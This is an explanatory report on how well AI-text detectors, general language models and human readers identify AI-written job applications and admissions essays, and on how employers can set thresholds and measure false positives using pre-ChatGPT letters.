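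Some applicants may use "humanisers", programs sold to disguise AI text, and studies disagree about how well each detector catches the disguised text. When Jabarian and Imas put their AI passages through a humaniser called StealthGPT, Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. Adam and colleagues found almost the reverse on 1,000 AI texts altered by paraphrasing and by nine commercial humanisers, with GPTZero catching 93.5% and Pangram 3.1 catching 49.7%.

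In Karr and colleagues' study, commercial humanisers defeated both detectors almost completely. GPTZero had trained its detector on output from what appears to be the same list of humanisers it used in its own test, which would give it an advantage there. The two studies also used different versions of both detectors. An employer therefore can't expect a detector's success against one humaniser to carry over to another.

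### Asking a general AI model

In May 2026 people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and critics mocked the magazine as naive. The writer was later cleared of misconduct. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* uses this case to introduce a large test of whether general models can now detect AI-written text.

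The researchers gave each model one document at a time, with no web access. The main comparison used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, which included student essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and academic writing. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-generated text. Of 9,687 English documents that the researchers were confident people had written, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. A difference of one error is too small to show which is less likely to flag human writing.

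Bradley Emi, a co-author of the paper, works at Pangram. Another co-author, Jenna Russell, also co-wrote Pangram's technical report on version 4. They have an interest in Pangram's figures looking good, but less obviously in showing that general models match its product.

The researchers tested more models on a sample of 860 documents. The table gives the share of documents for which each model correctly identified who wrote the prose.

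| | Fully human | Fully AI | Human ideas, AI prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 96.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 98.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 96.5% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.6% | 89.5% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.6% | 89.5% | 53.4% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 100% | 96.5% | not scored |

The texts in the last column are probably the closest to many job applications, since they include letters that a model wrote from an applicant's notes. The strongest models missed about a fifth of these texts. But the column also includes human text that a model barely edited. In the lightest version in one collection, the model changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its AI labels only above a certain amount of editing, so the researchers didn't score it on these texts.

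Accuracy varies widely between models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrongly attributed about one human document in seven to AI, so a recruiter who used it could reject many honest applicants. Older models also did poorly on prose, with average accuracy of 55% for GPT-4o (2024) and 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025), compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Warnings against asking a chatbot whether text is AI-written were therefore sensible until quite recently, and still apply to weaker models.

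The wording of the prompt may matter too. The researchers told the model to list the main features it noticed, quote an example of each, weigh the evidence, and only then estimate how much of the prose and ideas came from AI. They didn't test a one-line question asking whether AI wrote the text, which a recruiter might use instead.

General models can explain their verdicts, but the reason given is not necessarily what determined the verdict. For 9.5% of the fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5's explanation cited a date in the text as evidence that it was older than language models. Yet when the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, at most four of Opus's verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when the same question was asked twice. Recruiters have reason to be equally cautious when a model's explanation for flagging a letter is a particular phrase.

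At list prices, checking 1,000 documents averaging 751 words cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1.

The evidence on recent writing is weaker because nobody can be sure whether a person or AI wrote a given text. The researchers ran the strongest models on news articles published after all the models were released. These models attributed to AI between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram labelled human. Some of those attributions may have been correct. The same uncertainty applies to every new job application.

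### When a new model is released

Developers train a detector on examples from the models available at the time, but applicants can switch to a new model the day it appears. To measure how much this matters, Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on rewrites by a company's earlier model versions and tested them on rewrites by its next one. They used the rewrites by 23 model versions described earlier and the same 1% false-positive setting.

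Detectors trained on a company's earlier models caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor. The two exceptions were OpenAI's GPT-5, where the detector caught only 26.6%, and Meta's Muse-Glimmer, where it caught 3.8% after catching 99.2% for the previous release, Llama 4 Maverick. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version. Detectors trained on the newest OpenAI models also missed almost all of GPT-4's rewrites, so detector developers can't simply replace old examples with new ones.

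Vocabulary seems to explain much of this. Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each version used every word, with a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

P(w) and Q(w) are the two versions' frequencies for a word, and M(w) is their average. The result is 0 if the two versions use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. If both versions used only the words "shows" and "reveals", one in the proportion 80 to 20 and the other 20 to 80, their divergence would be 0.28.

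The further apart two versions were on this measure, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors. A simple detector based only on word frequencies also failed on the same releases, though none of this proves that word choice caused the misses.

GPTZero's *AI Detection* claims that its detector often recognises new models easily without an update. The 18 versions on which detection held up are consistent with that claim. But if applicants switched to a new model that was harder to detect, as Muse-Glimmer was, an employer would have no obvious sign of it, because the number of flags would fall much as it would if fewer applicants used AI.

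One response is to run many detectors and flag a text if any of them does. Nakajima and Mizuno combined detectors trained separately on each of the 23 versions. The combination caught at least 98% of each version's rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of human abstracts and their mistakes were independent, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. The actual rate was lower because the detectors flagged some of the same human abstracts. An employer who tries several products and acts on any flag also accumulates false positives.

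A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts. But it missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included some of them.

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram 3.3.2 at its normal settings. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts (0.02%). Of the 400 rewrites by each version, it missed from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Its miss rate also varied by subject, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences.

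These misses are compatible with Pangram 4.1 catching 97% of fully AI-generated text, because the tests differed. A model supplied both the ideas and the wording of the documents behind the 97% figure, whereas Nakajima and Mizuno's rewrites kept a scientist's ideas. The tests also used different versions of the detector, and Pangram retired version 3.3.2 at the end of September 2026. An average over texts from many models can also hide a very low detection rate for one of them.

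The choice of rewriting model clearly mattered, because every model was given the same abstracts and prompts. In Karr and colleagues' study, an earlier version of Pangram flagged 97% of the new abstracts that a model wrote from full articles, so the genre alone can't explain the misses. We can't tell how much Pangram 4.1 would improve on these results, because neither study tested it on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

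Both studies found almost no false positives on human text, with one in 5,000 documents in one study and none in 9,687 in the other. Recent versions of Pangram therefore seem unlikely to flag human writing. However, a letter that passes may still be AI-written, especially if the applicant supplied the ideas or used an unfamiliar model.

### What human readers can tell

Most evidence on human readers comes from outside ordinary hiring, but medical residencies are paid training jobs for new doctors. Applicants in the United States submit a personal statement of about 700 words. Between 74% and 78% of programmes use it when choosing whom to interview, according to *Distinguishing Between AI-Generated and Human-Written Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS) Personal Statements*.

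Research on these applications suggests that readers may struggle to recognise AI writing. Cumbo, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Can Residency Programs Detect Artificial Intelligence Use in Personal Statements?*, cite earlier studies suggesting that AI-generated statements may be indistinguishable from applicants' own. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence Usage in Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applications* cites several studies in which people were generally poor at recognising AI text. In the 2019 GLTR test, students did little better than guessing when they had no software, even though the models were much weaker than today's.

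In November 2023, Cumbo and colleagues ran 25 texts through GPTZero, Winston AI and Undetectable AI, a service that combines the results of other detectors. GPTZero and Winston AI recognised all five statements written by ChatGPT, but Undetectable AI rated one of them 100% human. The sample also included five statements that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Winston AI rated all five fully human, while GPTZero labelled two "likely a mix".

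GPTZero correctly labelled all ten excerpts from famous novels as human, but gave "mixed" labels to real applicants' unaided writing. A programme that tested the detector only on novels would have missed these mistakes. Five old statements from one programme are too few to estimate an error rate, and GPTZero's detector has changed since 2023. The paper also wrongly describes GPTZero as an OpenAI product.

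The orthopaedic study covered three years of real applications. Signs of AI use rose in recommendation letters, from 5.6% in 2022–23 to 17.6% in 2024–25, but fell in personal statements. Unless applicants disclosed their AI use, such figures have to be inferred from the finished text. The fall could mean that fewer applicants used AI, or that they used newer models and edited the results more carefully.

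Readers with a lot of experience of AI writing may do much better. Jabarian and Imas cite Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), who found that people who frequently use ChatGPT for writing detect AI text accurately. Jabarian and Imas accept this, but point out that expert reading isn't practical for very large numbers of texts. GPTZero objects that the 2025 paper compared readers with an early-2025 version of its detector without naming the version, so the comparison is weak evidence about the current product.

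These findings may not conflict, because doctors who select residents don't necessarily use chatbots much. A recruiter who uses one every day may notice patterns that a colleague misses, but neither normally finds out whether a guess was right. An employer could measure their accuracy by giving them letters from before ChatGPT mixed with AI letters for the same jobs, with dates and other clues removed. The AI letters should include some written from real applicants' notes, because letters generated from the advert alone would make the test too easy.

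## Setting a threshold and measuring false positives on past applications

An employer can test both software and human readers on applications sent before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Hardly any applicants had a chatbot then, so nearly every flag is a mistake, and the employer can estimate the number of false positives by counting the flags.

Without that count, a detector's results are easy to misread. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence Usage in Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applications* counted a personal statement as probably influenced by AI if Originality.ai scored it below 100 for human writing. That rule flagged 43 of 66 statements (65%) from the 2022–23 cycle. But programmes could start reading that year's applications on 28 September 2022, according to UC Davis Health's *Vascular Surgery Residency* timetable. Most of these applicants must have finished their statements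 about two months before ChatGPT came out, so 65% is probably close to the rule's false-positive rate. The paper nevertheless treats a figure of 43.5% in 2024–25 as a sign that more than 40% of applicants were using AI.

*Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (Spies, Ratts and Hagemann, 2026) used older essays as a baseline. GPTZero rated 12.3% of 1,000 personal essays from 2023–24 as less than 50% likely to be fully human, compared with 2.7% of 1,000 essays from 2021–22. Without the older essays, a reader might have attributed the whole 12.3% to AI.

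### From old letters to a threshold

The employer starts by collecting old applications for jobs similar to those it wants to screen for. These should include applications from people who were turned down, because the screen will run on everyone. Letters from successful applicants are easier to find, but they may be better written than most.

The next step is to clean the text. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) removed page headers, formatting codes and the essay questions so that the detector ran only on the applicant's prose. This changed the label on 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to not AI. Differences in punctuation can also mislead a detector. The human abstracts that Nakajima and Mizuno collected had straight quotation marks because of how databases store text, while the models produced curved ones. The researchers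 converted both to the same plain style before training their own detectors. An employer whose old application form altered punctuation has the same problem. New applications need exactly the same cleaning as old ones.

The employer then runs every old letter through one version of the detector, with the settings it will use on new applicants, and sorts the letters by score. Before looking for a threshold, it sets the highest false-positive rate it can tolerate, which Jabarian and Imas call a "policy cap". A 1% cap means the same thing for every detector, while the meaning of a score such as 0.7 may vary. The cap is also easier to think about as a number of people. If 2,000 honest applicants apply each year, a 1% cap allows about 20 wrongful flags.

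With 1,000 old letters and a 1% cap, the threshold is the tenth-highest score among those letters, and the screen flags any new letter that scores at least that high.

An employer can also report where each new letter would rank among the old ones:

p = (1 + number of old letters scoring at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of old letters)

Suppose six of 999 old letters score at least as high as a new one. Then p is 7 ÷ 1,000, or 0.007, and a 1% cap would flag the new letter. If honest applicants still write as they used to, only about 0.7% of honest letters would score this high, but that isn't the chance that this applicant is honest.

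Whoever sets the threshold should keep some old letters aside to check it, because a false positive rate that holds on one collection may not hold on another. In *NormDetect* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT flagged 21 of 7,521 human documents in a separate test set, 2.8 times the rate its threshold was set for. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, thresholds set to flag 1% of standard human test texts flagged more than 1% of web pages from before ChatGPT. These mistakes clustered on particular websites, probably because of page templates. False positives could cluster in the same way among cover letters based on one popular template.

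### Short answers need their own threshold

Because average scores vary more in short texts, more short human texts can land past a threshold by chance. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, give a formula for the simplest case, where human texts have the same average score at every length:

false-positive rate at length n = 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

Here n₀ is the length at which the employer set the threshold, z is the point on a bell curve that leaves the intended share above it, and Φ gives the share below any point. For an intended rate of 1%, z is 2.33. The false-positive rate would be 5% for texts half as long as n₀ and 12% for texts a quarter as long.

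Real detectors only partly followed the formula. Janga and Zhan set thresholds to flag 5% of human passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Binoculars flagged 16.7% of human passages at 50 tokens and 29.4% at 10 tokens. Average log-probability instead flagged fewer short passages, only 1.0% at 10 tokens. Short human passages scored as less predictable, probably because the scoring model had so little context, and this made them look less like AI.

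Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average false positive rate back to about 5% for every detector tested, but short passages still contained less evidence. With these thresholds, Binoculars caught 59% of AI passages at 200 tokens and 22% at 50. Janga and Zhan recommend giving no verdict at lengths where a detector catches too few AI passages, so most two-sentence screening answers would probably get no verdict.

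A single threshold can produce different false positive rates for different kinds of text, even when the lengths match. At 50 tokens, one log-probability threshold for all the material flagged 13.2% of human-written Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of human-written news. An employer who sets one threshold for cover letters and technical writing samples together could get the intended false positive rate overall, with a higher rate for one type and a lower rate for the other.

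### Comparing thresholds with an ROC curve

The employer can use old letters to measure how often a threshold flags honest writers. To measure how much AI writing the threshold catches, the employer also needs AI-written letters for the same jobs. The table uses invented results for 1,000 old letters and 500 AI-written letters.

| Threshold | Old letters flagged | False-positive rate | AI letters flagged | Detection rate |
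|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.2% | 150 | 30% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1% | 275 | 55% |
| 0.80 | 20 | 2% | 330 | 66% |
| 0.50 | 100 | 10% | 425 | 85% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for every possible threshold, with the false-positive rate along the bottom and the detection rate up the side. Random guessing produces a diagonal line because it flags the same share of both groups. A good detector's curve rises steeply at the left edge, where it catches a lot of AI text while flagging few human writers. The area under the curve is the AUROC used in earlier comparisons.

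The area under the curve includes thresholds that would flag 30% or 50% of honest applicants. No employer should use those, so the detection rate at the chosen false-positive cap is a better guide. Two detectors with the same area can have quite different detection rates at that cap.

Some published thresholds are also unsuitable for hiring. Jabarian and Imas's main results use the threshold that maximizes the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. In the invented table, that threshold is 0.50, where the difference is 75 points (85 minus 10), compared with 54 at 0.90. This method gives catching one more percentage point of AI text the same weight as avoiding one more percentage point of honest people flagged. They propose the policy cap partly because users may weigh missed AI text and false positives differently.

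Changing the threshold may make little difference in practice. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.71% of the human passages in one test at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so the passages it got wrong all scored 0.9 or higher. With such a tool, it is more useful to choose which labels and confidence levels count as a flag.

### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean 90%

A detector's scores are calibrated if they match real frequencies, so that about 90% of the texts scoring 0.9 were written with AI. Many detectors give scores between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities but aren't calibrated.

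Pangram's score scale can be misleading. In Jabarian and Imas's test, the threshold that best separated human and AI restaurant reviews was 0.0021, so a review scoring 0.01 would count as AI-written. For résumés the best threshold was 0.9994, but that figure means less because Pangram separated human and AI résumés completely, and many other thresholds would have worked as well.

Calibration also depends on the mix of texts. Suppose 100 test letters score about 0.9 and 90 of them are AI-written, so the score is well calibrated. If a real applicant pool has one-tenth as many AI-written letters for the same number of human ones, the same detector will give a score of about 0.9 to 9 AI-written letters and 10 human ones. Fewer than half of the letters with that score are then AI-written.

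### A talent programme's test of GPTZero

*Detecting Generative AI Usage in Application Essays* (Natarajan, Sánchez Hanno and Gittelson, 2024) reports a test on real applications to an unnamed programme that looks for promising young people around the world. Each applicant answered five essay questions. The researchers used the version of GPTZero available at the time to score 15,149 essays from early 2022, before ChatGPT, and 5,002 essays they had ChatGPT write in answer to the same questions.

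At a false-positive rate of 2%, GPTZero caught only 66% of the AI essays, although its area under the curve was 0.91. Conditions were favourable, since nobody had edited or paraphrased the AI essays. GPTZero has changed a great deal since, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a detector with a good area under the curve can still perform poorly at the low false-positive rates that matter.

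GPTZero's score was also badly calibrated. AI essays made up 25% of the test collection, so a calibrated score would have averaged about 0.25, but GPTZero's predictions differed widely from the real proportions. Natarajan and colleagues therefore converted the scores into probabilities that fitted the collection.

The converted scores also had a problem when the mix of essays changed. They averaged 0.10 on the 2022 essays alone, although almost none of those can have been written with AI, and 0.11 on 24,815 essays from early 2023. Natarajan and colleagues say that such an average equals the expected share of AI text, but that would mean about 10% of the essays from before ChatGPT were written with AI. They sensibly relied more on changes between the two years, and concluded that AI use in 2023 was limited.

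In their best-known argument, they call a false-positive rate of 2% or more untenable. The programme selected only 2% of applicants, so they argue that such a rate would risk mistakenly rejecting as many qualified candidates as the programme admitted.

Of 10,000 honest applicants, the programme would select 200 and the detector would wrongly flag 200, but these would mostly be different people. If flags were unrelated to merit, the detector would flag about 2% of the 200 best applicants, or 4 people. The programme would lose all 200 only if the detector flagged exactly those applicants. Flags could well be related to merit, and the scores did differ by gender and region, but even if the best applicants were five times as likely as average to be flagged, the programme would lose about 20 of them.

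A more serious problem is that the 2% applies to each essay, and everyone wrote five. If the programme disqualified people for a single flag and the mistakes were independent, it would disqualify about 9.6% of honest applicants, or 960 out of 10,000, including about 19 of the 200 it should have selected. The programme decided not to disqualify anyone on a score. The risk of wrongly treating 960 people as cheats seems a better reason for that decision than lost talent, since the programme could replace those 19 with candidates who were nearly as good. Natarajan and colleagues still think the scores could help to choose essays for closer inspection.

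### Six years of public-policy applications

The fullest evidence on false positives in applications comes from a study by Isley and colleagues. They obtained 7,462 applications to a competitive American master's programme in public policy, from three admissions cycles before ChatGPT and three after. Applicants wrote at least five essays of about 250 to 500 words each, and from 2023 they had to confirm that they had not used generative AI. The researchers used GPTZero's detector, which the company let them use for free, and repeated the main analysis with Pangram.

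The 2022 deadline was the day after ChatGPT's release, so the researchers treated that cycle's essays as human-written too. The table shows how often each detector flagged essays from the three early cycles, and how many applicants had at least one flagged essay. GPTZero also reports a confidence rating for each label.

| What counts as a flag | Essays 2020 | Essays 2021 | Essays 2022 | Applicants 2020 | Applicants 2021 | Applicants 2022 |
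|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 6.4% | 4.7% | 6.8% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
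| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 6.3% | 7.2% | 11.9% |

Isley and colleagues wanted an average false positive rate below 1% of applicants. Only two of the six definitions met this cap: GPTZero's "AI" label with high confidence, at 0.8%, and Pangram's "AI" label, at 0.3%. Counting "mixed" labels too would have cast suspicion on 3% to 12% of applicants who almost certainly had no chatbot to use.

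With GPTZero's strict label, the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay rose from 21.8% in 2023 to 45.1% in 2024 and 56.1% in 2025. With Pangram's "AI" label, the share was 45.9% in 2025. A false-positive rate of around 1% can explain very few of these flags, so a large share of the applicants very probably broke the rule they had signed. GPTZero flagged 29.4% of the individual essays in 2025, so the 56.1% does not mean that AI wrote most of the essays.

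The true share of rule-breakers could be higher, because the rule banned all use of generative AI, while the strict label is meant for essays that AI mostly wrote.

### What the admissions officers noticed

The programme did not run its essays through a detector, but its officers may still have suspected that some were written with AI. To test this, Isley and colleagues asked five officers to judge up to 100 essays from 2023 and 2024, half of which GPTZero had labelled human and half AI. The two groups of applicants had similar backgrounds. The officers rated each essay's quality and how likely it was to be AI-written, both on six-point scales.

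The officers' judgments had an area under the curve of 0.70, which is well above guessing but far below what detectors achieve. This figure combines officers who differed widely in ability or effort, including one who gave nearly every essay the same answer. It measures their agreement with GPTZero, because nobody knew for certain who had written the essays.

Half the essays in the set were AI. Of the essays that officers leaned towards calling AI, GPTZero classified 68% as AI and the rest as human.

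The officers' suspicions seem to have lowered their quality ratings. Each step towards "very likely AI" went with a rating about 0.11 points lower, after adjustment for the applicant's background and a separate measure of the essay's quality. GPTZero's result made no clear difference once the officers' suspicion was taken into account. Applicants who write their own essays could therefore lose marks for sounding like AI, even when no detection software is used.

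Isley and colleagues also estimated how AI essays affected applicants' chances of admission in the 2023 and 2024 cycles. In the raw figures, each flagged essay was associated with a chance of admission 7.7 percentage points lower. But applicants who used AI may have been weaker in other ways, so the researchers used about 400 facts from each file, including grades, test scores and recommendation letters, to predict both how many flagged essays an applicant would have and whether the programme would admit them. They then checked whether applicants with more flagged essays than predicted got in less often than predicted.

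The difference shrank to 1.5 points per flagged essay. Applicants with any flagged essays had 2.32 of them on average, which makes a penalty of about 3.5 points per applicant. When the researchers also adjusted for essay quality, the penalty rose to 2.6 points per flagged essay, or 6.0 per applicant, because AI had improved the writing and so hidden part of the penalty.

These estimates are less certain than the false-positive rates. The standard error on the 1.5-point figure is 0.6, so the true value could plausibly be from 0.3 to 2.7 points. The true value for 2023 alone could easily be zero. Officers may also have disliked something about these applicants that the 400 measures missed. Adjusting for quality is risky too, because AI itself changes quality. The researchers left out the 2025 decisions because the programme had overhauled its admissions process after seeing their early results.

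Spies and colleagues found no clear link between GPTZero's score and admission to medical school. But only 79 of the 815 applicants in that analysis were accepted, so the result is too imprecise to rule out a penalty of this size.

### How errors add up over several texts

In the table above, the applicant rates are several times the essay rates because each applicant had several chances to be flagged. If the mistakes were independent,

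share of honest applicants flagged = 1 − (1 − false-positive rate per text)^number of texts

GPTZero labeled 1.4% of essays from 2020 "AI" or "mixed". If errors on each essay were independent, 1 − 0.986⁵, or 6.8%, of applicants would have at least one of five essays flagged, and the study found 6.4%. For Pangram, which flagged 2.8% of essays from 2022, the same formula predicts 13.2%, and the study found 11.9%. The observed rates are slightly lower, probably because some people's style triggers flags on more than one essay, so fewer people are flagged overall. Pangram's strict "AI" label flags about 0.1% of essays, which amounts to about 0.5% of applicants over five essays.

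An employer who asks for a cover letter and four written answers is in the same position. To flag no more than 1% of honest applicants, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.2% for each text. It is simpler to take each past applicant's highest score across all five texts and set the threshold using those scores. This accounts for applicants who would be wrongly flagged on more than one text, without any formula, as long as the texts are similar enough for their scores to be compared.

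The same approach works for several detectors. When Nakajima and Mizuno set the thresholds of their 23 detectors together instead of one by one, the share of human abstracts flagged fell from 11.9% to about 1%. Together, the detectors still caught a median of 99.3% of each model's rewrites, but they missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's.

An applicant's risk of being falsely flagged also grows with each application. Someone who writes 20 letters without AI to employers with a 1% false-positive rate would have an 18% chance of at least one flag if the mistakes were independent. They probably aren't, because the same person wrote all the letters, so a few applicants may be flagged repeatedly while most never are.

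### How many old texts are enough

If a detector flags none of n human-written texts, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flags is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n.

| Rate to rule out | Texts needed, with no flags |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |

Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages. If the passages were independent, the upper limit on each detector's false positive rate would be about 0.6%. The limit is somewhat higher because the passages came from only 99 authors. If a detector always gave the same result for every passage by the same author, the test would amount to 99 separate cases and the limit would be 3%.

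Showing that the false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 human-written texts if the detector flags none of them, and about 4,700 if it flags one. Pangram wrongly flagged one of Nakajima and Mizuno's 5,000 human abstracts, and the 95% interval for its false positive rate runs from 0.0005% to 0.11%. Jabarian and Imas report results with the false positive rate capped at 0.01%, but they had only 1,992 human passages, and even no false positives in that many would be consistent with a rate of 0.15%.

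Setting a threshold takes more old texts than checking one, because the threshold depends only on the few highest scores. If an employer has 300 old letters and wants a 1% false positive rate, it will use the third-highest score as the threshold, and the true rate could easily be from 0.2% to 2.4%. In Janga and Zhan's simulations with 1,000 human texts, a 1% target produced true rates from about 0.5% to 1.7%.

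Rajendhran and colleagues set a threshold only where they expected at least 25 false positives among the human texts used to set it. With 80,000 human documents, they could set thresholds for false positive rates as low as 0.03%. An employer who followed the same rule would need 2,500 old letters for a 1% rate and 25,000 for 0.1%. Few employers have that many for similar jobs. A smaller employer would usually do better to keep the vendor's strict label and use its old letters only to check it. If none of 300 old letters is flagged, the false positive rate is probably below 1%.

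A handful of texts is almost useless for setting a threshold or measuring false positives. Spies and colleagues first tried GPTZero on five essays from their own files that they knew people had written, and the median score for human writing was 0.93. The median for the 1,000 applicants' essays from before ChatGPT was 0.83.

### Why old applications may not match today's honest ones

Using a threshold set on letters from 2021 means assuming that honest applicants still write the same way. The real false-positive rate will be higher than the measured one if they have picked up AI phrasing since then, and lower if they now avoid such phrasing or check their letters with a detector before sending them.

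The baseline can change even without chatbots. Between 2020 and 2022, the share of public-policy applicants with an essay that Pangram labelled "AI" or "mixed" rose from 6.3% to 11.9%. Isley and colleagues don't explain the rise, but more capable grammar checkers or a different mix of applicants could have contributed. An employer who had used only the 2020 essays would have expected too few flagged applicants in 2022.

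In the talent programme, average scores fell in some regions after ChatGPT came out. For applicants from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, the converted score dropped from 0.21 to 0.14. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the 2022 group may have been unusual, or that applicants in 2023 had checked their essays with detectors.

Application forms also change. The medical school's essay about a failure was optional in 2021–22 and compulsory in 2023–24, so the older essays came only from applicants who chose to write one. If an employer has rewritten its form since 2022, the old answers are a poor guide to how honest answers to the new questions would score.

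If the employer now lets applicants use AI to improve their wording, those who do so also count as honest, but letters from before ChatGPT contain almost no examples of AI-improved wording. Changing the threshold won't necessarily keep these applicants from being flagged. Karr and colleagues tried several thresholds on scientific abstracts from 2023–25, and none kept wrongful flags, flags on reworded abstracts and missed AI text low at the same time. Pangram flagged about 80% of the reworded abstracts at every threshold from 0.4 to 0.6.

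The best check is to score new letters of known origin. An employer could ask staff or recent recruits to write application letters under supervision, using only the tools its rule allows, and score them alongside the old ones. If the detector flagged none of a hundred such letters, the false-positive rate could still be 3%. But if it flagged five or six at a threshold meant to flag 1%, the employer would know that its old letters were no longer reliable for setting the threshold.

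## Checking which applicants are wrongly flagged

The false-positive rate can be low across all honest applicants but high in one group. Suppose 1,000 people write their own letters, 100 of them in a second language. The detector wrongly flags 9 of the 900 first-language writers (1%) and 11 of the 100 second-language writers (11%). An employer who looks only at the overall rate sees 20 wrong flags in 1,000, or 2%.

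The smaller the group, the more the average can hide:

highest possible rate in a group = overall rate ÷ the group's share of honest applicants

If 2% of honest applicants are wrongly flagged overall, the rate could be as high as 20% in a group that makes up 10% of honest applicants, and 50% in a group that makes up 4%.

### Second-language writers and the detectors of 2023

Much of the concern about unequal errors goes back to one small study, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. In March 2023, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors, including GPTZero, Originality.ai and OpenAI's free detector. They used 91 essays, dating from 2020 or earlier, that people had posted on a Chinese educational forum as answers to the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. For comparison, they used 88 essays by American eighth-grade pupils, who are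 usually 13 or 14.

On average, the detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the pupils' essays. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 (98%) were flagged by at least one detector. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* wrongly attributes the 98% figure to a single detector.

Liang and colleagues attribute the false flags to low perplexity. The 18 TOEFL essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others. A writer with a smaller English vocabulary more often picks the common word, to which a scoring model assigns a higher probability. Suppose that at some point in a letter the model gives "hard" a probability of 0.2 and "gruelling" 0.002, which are surprisals of 2.3 and 9.0 bits. If a 100-word passage contains ten choices like this, picking the rarer word each time raises the average surprisal by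 0.66 bits and multiplies the perplexity by about 1.6, assuming the other words stay equally predictable.

To test the explanation, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, and the average share of essays flagged fell to 11.77%. They then had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the pupils' essays, and the share flagged rose to 56.65%.

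The first result is much better evidence about vocabulary than the second. ChatGPT had reworded both sets of essays, so the detectors may have flagged the simplified ones partly because of the AI editing. AI editing can't easily explain the fall in flags on the TOEFL essays, where the detectors flagged the candidates' own wording about five times as often as the wording ChatGPT had improved. But 11.77% isn't a false-positive rate in the usual sense, because the reworded essays were no longer entirely written by humans.

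Besides first language, the two groups differed in their tasks and probably in age, and a pupil's spelling mistakes can make a text less predictable. The samples were small, but a gap of 56 percentage points is far too large to be chance. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already four years old.

Liang and colleagues made a fairer comparison using 1,574 papers accepted by an AI conference, all submitted before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after adjusting for review ratings. The p-value was 0.033, so the evidence is modest, and a difference in perplexity doesn't show how many abstracts a detector would flag.

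### What later tests found

Turnitin, a company that sells a detector to schools and universities, replied that the TOEFL essays were all under 150 words. Its own retest used up to 2,000 texts of each kind, grouped by the writer's first language and by length. For texts of 300 words or more, it found no significant difference between first- and second-language writers. For texts of 150 to 300 words, the gap was larger and the error rate was significantly above the company's 1% target.

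Turnitin presents the retest as evidence that its detector isn't biased, and it now requires at least 300 words. Many cover letters and nearly all screening answers are shorter than that, so the less favorable result, for shorter texts, is the relevant one for employers.

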